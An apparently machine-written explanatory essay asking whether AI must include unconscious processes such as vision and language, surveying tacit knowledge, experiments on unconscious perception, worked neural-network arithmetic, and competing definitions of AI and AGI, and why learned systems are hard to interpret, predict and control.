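# Whether artificial intelligence must include unconscious processes such as vision and language, and why these are hard to control

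## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

People recognise a familiar face at a glance and understand a sentence in their own language as fast as they hear it, but they cannot say how they do either. Knowledge like this, which people can use but cannot state, is usually called tacit knowledge. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge on such cases. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he pointed out that almost any description of a friend's face will fit millions of other people, though anyone who knows the friend could pick him out from all of them. British police at the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, and even then the picture served only as one clue among others. Speakers similarly attend to what a word means and hardly at all to its sound. If a speaker says "table" twenty times while listening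 to the sound, the meaning fades.

One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) starts from here. It has four steps.

1. The aim of AI is to make machines do what minds do.
2. Most of what minds do, including most of seeing and using language, happens unconsciously.
3. Nobody can write unconscious processes down as rules, so machines have to learn them from examples.
4. What a machine learns in this way is hard for people to interpret, predict and control.

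If all four hold, then any AI that deserves the name will contain parts that its own makers understand poorly and cannot fully govern.

Subbarao Kambhampati's 2021 column in Communications of the ACM comes close to this claim. He wrote that people can recognise faces and objects but have no conscious theory of how they do it, so attempts to give computers the relevant knowledge failed, and machine perception took off only once the internet supplied large amounts of labelled data. He traced worries about interpretability and robustness "rather directly" to this reliance on learning. But he did not think the argument extended from tasks like recognising faces to everything people might want a machine to do. He attributed a good part of the problem to researchers who insist on learning even where people have explicit rules to offer, as when a team trained a system on billions of examples to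 solve Rubik's Cube, a puzzle with simple rules.

### What would count as evidence

Whether AI has to do what minds do depends partly on how AI is defined. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, quoted in The British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, wrote that AI seeks to make computers do "the sorts of things that minds can do". The international terminology standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), defines an AI system by its outputs and its human-defined objectives and does not mention minds. Someone who prefers the standard's definition can reject the premise that AI has to do what minds do.

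Psychologists use experiments on volunteers and evidence from people with brain damage to study how much of seeing and speaking is unconscious. How hard it is to interpret, predict and control learned systems is also an empirical question, which researchers study by experimenting on the systems themselves.

The claim about rules is more awkward because logic alone does not establish it. Even if people cannot state what they know, somebody else might be able to state it and program it. Kurt Fenstermacher made this objection in a 2005 abstract, reproduced in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*. He argued that people's inability to explicate a piece of knowledge does not imply that nobody can represent it formally. Polanyi had already conceded part of this. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and that it may be possible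 to find out how cyclists keep their balance, even though cyclists manage without knowing. He added that such studies always remain incomplete. The claim therefore has to rest on what happened when engineers tried to write the rules, and on some account of why they failed.

In their proposal for the Dartmouth summer project of the 1950s, quoted in *Book and Software Reviews*, the founders of the field started from the opposite conjecture, that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed, and drew a stronger conclusion than the four steps do. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recounts that Dreyfus held that computers would never drive cars, because driving depends on skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. Driverless cars now carry passengers. Dreyfus's inference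 left out the possibility that a machine might learn the skill without such instructions, which the step "so machines have to learn them" includes. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, counts the recent advances as a strong validation of Polanyi, although Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge was what separated people from computers.

### Unconscious processes, conscious results and felt experience

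In this argument, a process is unconscious if the person can neither report its steps nor deliberately direct them, though its result can be conscious. Someone who spots a friend across the street is conscious of the friend but cannot report the work her brain did between the light reaching her eyes and the moment of recognition. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought that most mental activity is like this. In *Consciousness*, a draft book chapter, Minsky (2005) suggested that slower, more verbal, one-thing-at-a-time thinking mostly starts when other mental activity runs into an obstacle.

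The terms "tacit" and "unconscious" overlap but differ in meaning. Polanyi gave the example of a skier who is intensely aware of controlling every part of his body but could not explain the principles by which he keeps his balance. At the other extreme, he cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. The difference matters less to a programmer than to a psychologist, because neither the skier nor the people in the experiment could describe the steps they followed.

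The word "conscious" also has two senses, which the philosopher Ned Block separated. Block (1994), in *On a Confusion About a Function of Consciousness*, calls a mental state access-conscious when its content is "poised" for use in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He says that being able to report the content is the best practical guide to access, but he does not require it, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees can have access-conscious states. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, explains that being poised is a disposition, so a person can have access to something she is not currently using. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to have a pain or to see red. Block objected that people confuse the two. For example, some patients with damage to the visual cortex guess correctly about objects they say they cannot see, and theorists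 had concluded that the function of felt experience must be to make information usable. But these patients also lack access, which explains their difficulty using the information just as well.

The argument about AI needs only access, because whether a machine feels anything while processing a picture doesn't affect how easily an engineer can work out what it is doing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study that looks for something like conscious access inside language models, also treats access as purely functional and takes no position on experience. It uses "automatic" for processing outside the small set of representations a model can put into words.

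The argument risks confusing two properties. In people, a process is "unconscious" if the person cannot report it. In machines, the worry is that an engineer cannot decode the process. A pocket calculator reports nothing about how it multiplies, yet its designers know every step. Unconscious processing alone therefore cannot explain why a trained system is hard to understand. On the argument as stated, the difficulty comes from learning.

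### Interpreting, predicting and controlling

Interpreting a system means explaining its behaviour by what happens inside it, which takes more than getting the system to give reasons. The ISO/IEC standard, as quoted by Holistic AI, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A language model can give a fluent explanation of this kind that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

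Predicting a system means saying beforehand what it will do or, more modestly, whether the outcome will be good. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the more modest meaning, on the reasonable ground that people often use AI to get outputs they could not have produced or foreseen themselves. Control, in the same paper, means that people can halt a system whenever they need to, overrule its decisions and correct its mistakes.

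The paper's main example shows how well a system's success can be predicted without examining its inner workings. It imagines six self-driving cars with the same average performance of 62.5%, but with failures distributed differently across winding and foggy roads. For one car, success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a simple curve fitted to that variable gives a good estimate, before a trip, of the car's chance of completing it.

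The same kind of car can show how prediction, intervention and interpretation are each possible without the other two. If the passengers have no brake or other way to take over, and nobody has examined the car's network, the fleet's manager can still predict the car's behavior from trip records, but she can't stop it or explain it. If the car has a brake but its failures follow no known pattern, a passenger can stop it at any time without being able to say when it will go wrong or how its network detects the road. After a crash in a car without a brake, an investigator might work out from the saved internal numbers that the network misclassified a wet patch as the edge of the road. She has then interpreted that failure, but she may not know which other patches would have the same effect, and nobody on board could have intervened.

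In practice the three depend on one another. Being able to stop a system is not much use to someone who does not know when to stop it, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* quotes other researchers who say that effective human control requires predictability. Still, a result about one does not automatically carry over to the others. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver out of rules of roughly the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of kind D, try method M". Anyone could read the rules, yet Minsky wrote in *Why People Think Computers Can't* that such programs solved problems in ways their programmers could not anticipate. So being able to read a program's rules does not guarantee being able to predict what it will do, and an unreadable network may still be fairly predictable.

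### Rules, numbers and networks

A symbolic system applies explicit rules to symbols that stand for concepts people use, such as "nose" or "verb". An engineer can read such a rule, disagree with it and change it.

A subsymbolic system works with many numerical variables, each finer-grained than the concepts people use to describe the task. Such a system can be good at finding noses without any single variable corresponding to "nose". The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky turned this idea into a theory.

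Minsky illustrated the difference with an arch made of three blocks. In a symbolic description, a link records that one block supports the top block, and a program can use the link to infer that the top block will fall if someone takes the support away. A network of bare numbers records only how strong a connection is, not what kind it is. Minsky therefore thought such networks were good at recognising patterns but unsuited to reflective thought. The language models of the 2020s have made his claim about reflective thought hard to defend in its original form, though his description of what the numbers record is easier to defend.

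The main subsymbolic systems today are neural networks. A network consists of simple units, each of which takes in some numbers and puts out one. Take a unit with three inputs, and let them be the brightness of three neighbouring points in a photograph, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white): 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The unit has a weight for each input, say 2, −3 and 1, and a constant, say −0.5. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds everything up:

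(0.9 × 2) + (0.2 × −3) + (0.5 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.2

A common rule then replaces negative totals with zero and keeps positive ones, so the output is 1.2. If the first two points swap places, the total is −2.3 and the output is 0. This unit therefore responds to a bright point to the left of a dark one, which might be part of an edge.

Nobody has to choose those weights by hand. In training, a program compares the output with the correct output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Suppose the correct output was 2.0, so the unit fell short by 0.8. One standard procedure multiplies the shortfall by a small step size, here 0.1, and then by each input, and adds the results to the weights. The weights become 2.072, −2.984 and 1.04, and the constant rises by 0.08 to −0.42. With the same inputs, the unit now gives about 1.37, which is closer to 2.0. Training repeats this over a great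 many examples.

A real network arranges its units in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's activation is the list of numbers the network computes there for a given input. The three-input unit was easy to read because its inputs were points in a picture. A unit several layers up takes in the outputs of hundreds or thousands of other units, and a weight of −3 on one of those outputs means very little until someone works out what the other unit does. Developers can print every weight and activation, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

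A language model is a neural network that works on text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the common design, in which the list at each position at first encodes little more than which token is there, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. The model uses the final list to score every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the", and the vocabulary contains only "mat", "sofa" and "moon", with scores of 3, 2 and 1. The usual formula raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program picks a token, often at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs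 the network again.

Ordinary text supplies the right answers for training, since it contains the token that comes next. Developers usually then train the network further on the kinds of answers they want. They choose the network's design, the texts and the training procedure, but no one writes down a rule of grammar or a description of a cat.

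## How much of human vision and language is unconscious?

The second step of the argument is that most of vision and language use is unconscious. The weaker version of this claim is that people who are aware of a face or a sentence cannot report how they made sense of it. The stronger version is that people can make sense of faces and sentences without being aware of them at all. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker version, but most of the experiments and nearly all of the disputes concern the stronger one.

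### Seeing a checkerboard

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz gave the classic account of the unreportable steps in vision in his *Treatise on Physiological Optics*, which he completed in 1867. Many different arrangements of lamps and objects would send the same light to the eye, so the light alone does not determine what is in front of it. Helmholtz compared seeing to an astronomer calculating where the stars are from how they look at different times of year. The astronomer knows the laws of optics and can write out each step, while someone looking at a chair gets its position and shape right without knowing any optics or noticing any steps. Helmholtz called the process that leads from the light to the perception an unconscious inference.

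A 1995 picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson shows such an inference going wrong. A cylinder stands on a checkerboard and casts a soft shadow across it. A dark square outside the shadow looks much darker than a light square inside it, but on the page they are exactly the same grey.

The light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. Suppose that on a real board, 100 units of light fall on each square in the open and 50 on each square in the shadow, and that dark squares reflect 30% and light squares 60%. The dark square in the open sends 100 × 0.3 = 30 units, and the light square in the shadow sends the same amount, 50 × 0.6 = 30. To work out how much each square reflects, the visual system has to divide the light it receives by the light falling on the square, which the eye cannot measure separately. It works as if it assumed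 that a dim region with blurred edges next to a solid object is a shadow. Dividing 30 by 100 and 30 by 50 then gives 0.3 and 0.6, which are right for a real board but wrong for the picture, where the "shadow" is only darker ink.

If the viewer covers everything except the two squares, they look the same. When she removes the cover, they look different again, no matter how well she knows that they match. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor explained this by arguing that perceptual systems rely on sensory signals and their own assumptions, with little access to what the person believes. Psychologists still disagree about how far beliefs can change what people see. In this case, at least, the viewer sees the squares clearly but can neither report her visual system's correction for the shadow nor stop it.

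### Judging a sentence

Speakers also follow rules of grammar that most of them cannot state. Someone who hears "You ate ham with something" can ask "What did you eat ham with?", but someone who hears "You ate ham and something" cannot ask "What did you eat ham and?" English speakers understand the second question but reject it at once, and most can say only that it sounds wrong. The short word at the end is not the problem, since the first question also ends in one. In his 1967 doctoral thesis, the linguist John Ross described the rule that a question word cannot come from only one of two parts joined by "and". "What did you buy and eat?" is fine because "what" is the object of both verbs. Parents do not teach children this rule, and few adults have heard of it.

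Noam Chomsky built a theory of language on judgements of this kind. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he held that all speakers have mastered a system of rules for their language but are not aware of the rules, and perhaps cannot become aware of them. He called this knowledge tacit and held that what speakers say about it may be mistaken.

The philosopher John Searle objected in 1990 that people have no unconscious knowledge of Chomsky's rules of grammar. When a person turns her head to the left, her eyes swing to the right by just the amount that keeps the image still. Nobody thinks she is unconsciously following a rule, even though one could write the reflex down as a rule, because it results from how her nerves are connected. Searle thought that a state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. Chomsky's rules could not, so on Searle's view there are only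 neurons, which behave as if they followed rules. Chomsky answered that Searle had given no good reason to make access to consciousness the test of what is mental.

The argument about AI does not depend on settling this dispute. Speakers cannot tell a programmer what the rule is, whether they follow a hidden rule or merely have brains that conform to one. If anything, Searle's position is worse for the programmer, since there may be no rule in the speaker's head to find.

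### Responding to things that people say they did not see

The patients with damage to the visual cortex whom Block discussed have what neurologists call blindsight. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described one of them, D.B., in 1974. Surgeons had removed part of his visual cortex, and he said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. When asked to guess, he could point to a light there, tell a vertical line from a horizontal one and tell an X from an O, if they were large enough. In a 2007 study, Navindra Persaud and colleagues had another patient, G.Y., bet on his guesses. He correctly judged whether a pattern was present on about 70% of trials, but he placed the larger of two bets after only about half of his correct answers. This suggests he often did not know he was right.

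The philosopher Ian Phillips thinks that patients with blindsight see consciously but very badly. To answer the question "Did you see it?", a patient has to decide how strong an impression must be to count as seeing. A cautious patient with a faint, odd impression of an X may well say no. If the experimenter then makes him choose between X and O, that impression will be enough to guide his choice. Asking patients to bet on their answers does not fully solve this problem, because a cautious person may bet low on a correct hunch.

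Phillips argued the point more generally in a published debate with Block. He held that supposed cases of unconscious perception are either conscious seeing that people under-report or brain activity that does not amount to the person perceiving anything. Block agreed that under-reporting is a real problem, but replied that it poorly explains the best experiments, in which people fail even a forced choice about a stimulus that still affects what they do.

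Many of those experiments use priming, in which one word or number (the prime) affects the response to the next. The experimenter flashes the prime for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately replaces it with a meaningless pattern, the mask, so that people say they saw no prime. Anthony Marcel used this method around 1980 with words that have two meanings. People recognise "wrist" as a word faster after "palm". If they had just read "tree" and could see "palm", they were no faster, presumably because they took "palm" to mean the plant. When a mask hid "palm", they recognised "wrist" faster even after "tree", as though both meanings were active at once. Critics, most forcefully Daniel Holender in 1986, replied that Marcel had not shown that his participants saw nothing of the hidden words.

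Stanislas Dehaene is a leading advocate of global workspace theory, the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available. In 1998, he and his colleagues ran a more tightly controlled version of the experiment. Participants pressed a key to show whether a number was larger or smaller than 5. Just before that number appeared, a masked number was shown for 43 milliseconds. Participants answered about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5, and recordings of brain activity showed that the hidden number had already begun to prepare one hand to respond.

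Priming from a hidden word does not always show that people read the whole word unconsciously. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald had people practise sorting visible words, including "smut" and "bile", into pleasant and unpleasant. When they then flashed "smile" as a masked prime, it acted as an *unpleasant* word. The participants had apparently processed fragments of the unpleasant words they had practised rather than the whole word. Other experimenters have found priming from hidden words that participants never practised, so fragments cannot explain all such priming, but the effects are small.

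The "attentional blink" provides better evidence that people process the meaning of words they cannot report. This is a period of 400 to 600 milliseconds after someone spots one target in a rapid stream of items, during which she tends to miss the next. Luck, Vogel and Shapiro (1996), in *Word meanings can be accessed but not reported during the attentional blink*, recorded the brain's electrical response to words shown in this period. They measured a change in voltage that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word does not fit its context. Teaching material from the Open University describes a 1998 version of the experiment, in which participants first saw a context word such as "shoe" for a full second. The critical word might then be "foot", which fits, or an unrelated word. Participants often missed the critical word, but the response still differed according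 to whether it fitted, so their brains must have processed its meaning.

But the participants answered a second or two later, so they may have been briefly aware of the word and then lost it. Luck and colleagues placed the loss after perception, at a stage such as short-term memory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people process meanings they cannot report afterwards, but weaker evidence that they were unaware of the word when it appeared.

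### How to tell that someone was unaware

Estimates of what the brain can do with an unseen stimulus range from low-level analysis to reasoning. *The human visual system differentially represents subjectively and objectively invisible stimuli* (2021) attributes much of the controversy to disagreement about how to measure awareness. Subjective measures rely on people's reports of whether they saw anything. With objective measures, people must choose between options, such as a square and a circle, and are counted as unaware only if they do no better than chance.

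Phillips's point about cautious reporting is an objection to subjective measures. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* (2024) argues that objective measures may err the other way, leading experimenters to count people as aware when they were not, because information people processed unconsciously might help them guess right.

Objective tests are also easy to misuse. Suppose 100 people each get a faint glimpse of a hidden word, enough to score 55% in the long run on a test where guessing gives 50%. If each person does 40 trials, about a third will score 50% or less by chance. A researcher who keeps only those people and calls them unaware will wrongly attribute the effects of their faint glimpses to unconscious processing. The psychologist David Shanks drew attention to this mistake in 2017. Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017) argued in *What We Talk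 about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing* that researchers will inevitably overestimate what happens unconsciously as long as they can choose freely among methods and measures.

Researchers can look for evidence of unconscious processing without having to prove that awareness was zero. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (2008) recommends looking for a change in the experiment that has opposite effects on awareness and on processing. Dirk Vorberg and colleagues found such a case in 2003, using small arrows as primes. Under some conditions, lengthening the delay before the mask made the arrow harder to identify but increased its influence on the next response. If people responded to the arrow only because they could see it, its influence should have shrunk. The result is hard to explain by faint awareness of the arrow, but the task required only a simple response to a simple shape, so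 it provides little evidence about reading or reasoning.

Among the boldest claims, going much further than those about arrows, was a 2012 report by Asael Sklar and colleagues that people could read phrases and do sums without awareness. They showed a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" to one eye and hid it from awareness by showing bright, changing patterns to the other. Participants then read the answer, "2", aloud slightly faster than other numbers. In related experiments, participants began to see hidden phrases sooner when they were odd, such as "I ironed coffee", than when they were sensible.

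These findings have not held up well. In 2018, Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data, allowing for differences between the numbers as well as between the people, and found weaker evidence than the original report. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues tested the language claim in ten large experiments, also published in 2018. They found no sign that people understood hidden phrases or even single words, though simple visual properties, such as the length of a sentence, had an effect. Their result applies to one method of hiding words, and people may process more under other methods. *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing* (2025) describes a field that swings between claims of high-level unconscious processing and criticism of flawed methods, but on sentences and sums the sceptics currently have the stronger case.

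### Learning patterns and explaining choices

People can learn from what they consciously see without knowing what they have learned. In 1967 Arthur Reber asked volunteers to memorise strings of the letters P, S, T, V and X, without telling them that a set of rules fixed which letters could follow which. He later told them that there were rules and asked them to judge which new strings followed them. They got about 79% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but could not state the rules.

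Reber concluded that his volunteers had learned an abstract grammar unconsciously. In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau offered a simpler explanation, that the volunteers had learned which pairs of letters were permitted. In their experiments, people who had studied only those pairs could also sort new strings well, and people who had studied whole strings could recognise which pairs had occurred. Reber's volunteers may therefore have been at least partly conscious of what they knew, and unable to state the rules because they had never formed any.

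Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson studied how people explain their own choices. In one study from their 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 12% of the shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

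Ben Newell and David Shanks disputed this reading in a 2014 critical review. They argued that a fair test of awareness must be reliable and sensitive, come soon after the behaviour, and cover what actually produced it. Position may not have produced the shoppers' choices. If shoppers went from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed no worse than the last, they would tend to end up on the right. They would then be correct to deny choosing a pair for its position, and they might have been able to describe the comparison if asked.

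That reply works less well against a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, they secretly handed over the rejected photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. On many of the others, they explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that the chosen face lacked and that therefore could not have caused the choice. The experiment shows that people can make up a fluent and sincere explanation after the fact, though not that they are usually wrong about their reasons.

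### Ten bits against a billion

None of these experiments measures how much of mental life is unconscious, though a much-quoted pair of numbers may seem to. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option from about a thousand.

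Their figure for behaviour comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. At 5 characters a word, that is 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

Small differences in how hard the typist strikes a key do not count, since they do not change the text. To check that slow fingers were not the cause, Zheng and Meister looked at people who memorise a Rubik's Cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A record-holder who inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds therefore took in about 11.8 bits a second.

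For the senses, they started with the cones, the cells in the eye that respond to light in daytime. One cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, and an eye has about 6 million cones, so together they can transmit roughly 1.6 billion bits a second. The optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain, has a million fibres. Each fibre can fire about 50 times a second when strongly driven and carries about 2 bits each time, so the nerve carries at most 100 million bits a second. The data rate therefore falls at least tenfold before the signal leaves the eye.

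The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. The paper's table runs from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The rate also depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) collects estimates that speech carries about 39 bits a second measured by its sounds, but about 13 measured by its words. Neither range makes much difference to a hundred-millionfold gap.

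A more serious difficulty is that the two figures measure different things. The figure for the eye counts every difference the cones can signal, while the figure for behaviour counts only differences that change the outcome of a task. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a person turning one face of a Rubik's Cube makes a single choice, but her fingers also have to find their grip, balance their forces and correct themselves by touch, and the behavioural figure includes none of this. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the behavioural estimate convincing for conscious tasks.

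Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way for information to enter the brain and stay there. Their example is a kitten raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex adapts to them. If the kitten first had to allow for edges at any angle across 180 degrees and now sees only a 40-degree range, it has learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that people unconsciously store everything they see. The estimate does not measure the processing needed to recognise a face, which may be enormous even if only a name is remembered. Jiang adds that nobody has yet measured whether a faster stream of plans or meanings runs inside the brain without reaching behaviour.

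The numbers therefore support the conclusion that a great deal of selecting and combining happens between the typist seeing the text and pressing the next key, and that she can report almost none of it. They don't show that 99.999999% of the mind is unconscious, a figure that comes from dividing 10 by a billion.

### What the disputes leave standing

Sceptics have mostly disputed claims that people were unaware of a stimulus, a pattern or a reason. That objection does not apply to Adelson's squares or Ross's sentences, because the viewer sees the squares and the speaker hears every word. But they cannot report how they arrived at a shade of grey or a judgement of "wrong". Even if Phillips is right that every blindsight patient has faint conscious vision, a programmer would still learn very little by asking those patients, or anyone else, how they recognise an X.

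The bolder claim, that complex thought can be unconscious, has weaker support. There is reasonable evidence that a hidden number or arrow can slightly influence a response, and that people process the meanings of words they cannot report a second later. But there is only poor evidence that people can understand a sentence or work out a sum without being aware of it. An argument about AI that relied on complex unconscious thought would be weak, though the four steps do not rely on it.

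## Must a system see or use language to count as artificial intelligence?

People cannot report most of the steps by which they see a chair or understand a sentence. This matters for AI only if an AI has to do the same kinds of things, and "has to" could mean three things:

- AI needs a particular ability, such as sight.
- AI needs some kind of perception or language, but any kind will do.
- AI needs some processing of the kind that people cannot report.

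A system that can read but not see counts as AI if any kind of perception or language is enough, but not if sight is required. The four-step argument depends only on the claim about unreportable processing, of which sight and language are the best-known examples. Whether any of these claims is true depends on how one defines AI.

### Doing what minds do

The proposal that gave the field its name deals more with language than with vision. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve at the time, and improve themselves. They speculated that a large part of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Vision was not one of their seven topics, and they mentioned sensory data only once, as material from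 which a machine might form abstractions.

The Dartmouth proposal was based on the conjecture that people could describe intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. One of its topics was how to arrange artificial neurons so that they form concepts. The conjecture doesn't require anyone to write down how people see and speak. A programmer who specifies exactly how a network adjusts its weights has described a kind of learning precisely, even if she has no idea what the network will learn. The finished list of weights is also a precise description, though nobody can read it. The proposal therefore neither requires unreportable processing nor rules it out.

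In her 2016 book *AI: Its Nature and Future*, Boden included vision in AI. She pointed out that people call some of the things minds do intelligent, such as reasoning, but not others, such as seeing. She counted both because both draw on psychological skills that help humans and animals reach their goals. On her definition, recognising faces is a proper task for AI. But she was describing what the field as a whole tries to do, so a program can belong to AI without being able to see, just as a heart surgeon is a doctor without treating eye diseases.

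The vision scientists Hurlbert and Poggio set a stricter standard in their 1988 essay *Making Machines (and Artificial Intelligence) See*. They imagined a program that steers a fly towards a possible mate with rules such as "if the dark spot moves right, turn right". These rules work only if something else has already found the spot. A "truly intelligent program", they wrote, would start with the raw picture from the fly's eye. By this standard, any program that receives its input ready-made has skipped the hard part. This is a strange standard to apply to all thinking, because a judge can reason well about a case from written testimony without having seen the events.

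### Reaching goals by any means

Other definitions require only that a system succeed. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, later defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He added that AI researchers need not limit themselves to methods found in living things.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this idea into mathematics in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a definition that covered human intelligence but also allowed for other kinds. Their "agent" can be anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment and sends back actions. They defined its intelligence, Υ, as

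Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces that environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could produce and gives more weight to simpler ones.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simplest environment, 0.4 in the next and nothing in the most complex scores

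(0.8 × 1/4) + (0.4 × 1/8) + (0 × 1/32) = 0.25

An agent that earns 0.4, 0.4 and a perfect 1 scores only about 0.18, because its success comes in the environment that counts least.

The formula does not refer to sight or language. Every observation is a string of symbols, whether it encodes a photograph or a temperature. An agent that cannot interpret photographs loses reward only in environments where photographs matter. Environments with streets and conversations presumably need very long programs, and an environment whose program is 1,000 bits longer than another's gets 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight. So in principle, an agent that could neither see nor speak might outscore a person.

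Some people will reject the measure for that reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the preference for simplicity that Legg and Hutter used to justify their weights. With different weights, a world full of pictures could count for much more. The measure is also hard to turn into a real test because no program can work out K for every environment, as Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They estimated scores by testing learning algorithms on randomly generated programs. The formula is useful here mainly because it shows that a precise definition of intelligence can leave out the senses, language and human beings.

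### Matching a range of human abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The list has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system has to score all 100 points to count as AGI. They assessed two of OpenAI's models:

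| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Seeing and hearing account for 20 points. Eight of the points for working memory also depend on remembering sounds and images, so a system that handles only text can score at most 72 out of 100. Under this definition, a system that falls short in sight, hearing or reading is not AGI, which supports the claim that AI needs particular abilities, at least for *general* intelligence.

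The choice of senses is debatable. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains of the psychological theory, including smell and touch. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors, but it is not clear why recognising a voice should count as a mental ability if recognising velvet by touch does not.

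The weights are also debatable, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system unable to retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Human cases support this doubt. Blindness and severe amnesia would each lower a system's score by about 10 points, but a blind person can have a successful career as a scientist, while someone who forgets every conversation within minutes probably cannot.

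*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging, which allows strength in one domain to make up for failure in another. One alternative is to multiply the ten domain scores and take the tenth root. A zero in any domain then makes the total zero, so a blind system would score zero overall, and so would GPT-5, because it scored zero for storing memories.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score that gives half its weight to sensing and movement. The other half is the average of the scores for quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A text-only system with full marks in three of these but zero for visual reasoning, sensing and movement would score 0.5 × 3/4, or 37.5%. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, a system with the same strengths could get up to 72%. Both scores draw on the same psychological theory, so the theory alone does not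 determine how much sight matters.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a fixed list prevents people from redefining AGI around whatever the latest system does well, which is a real temptation. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had given no evidence and no definition. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it could not be used to check Huang's claim.

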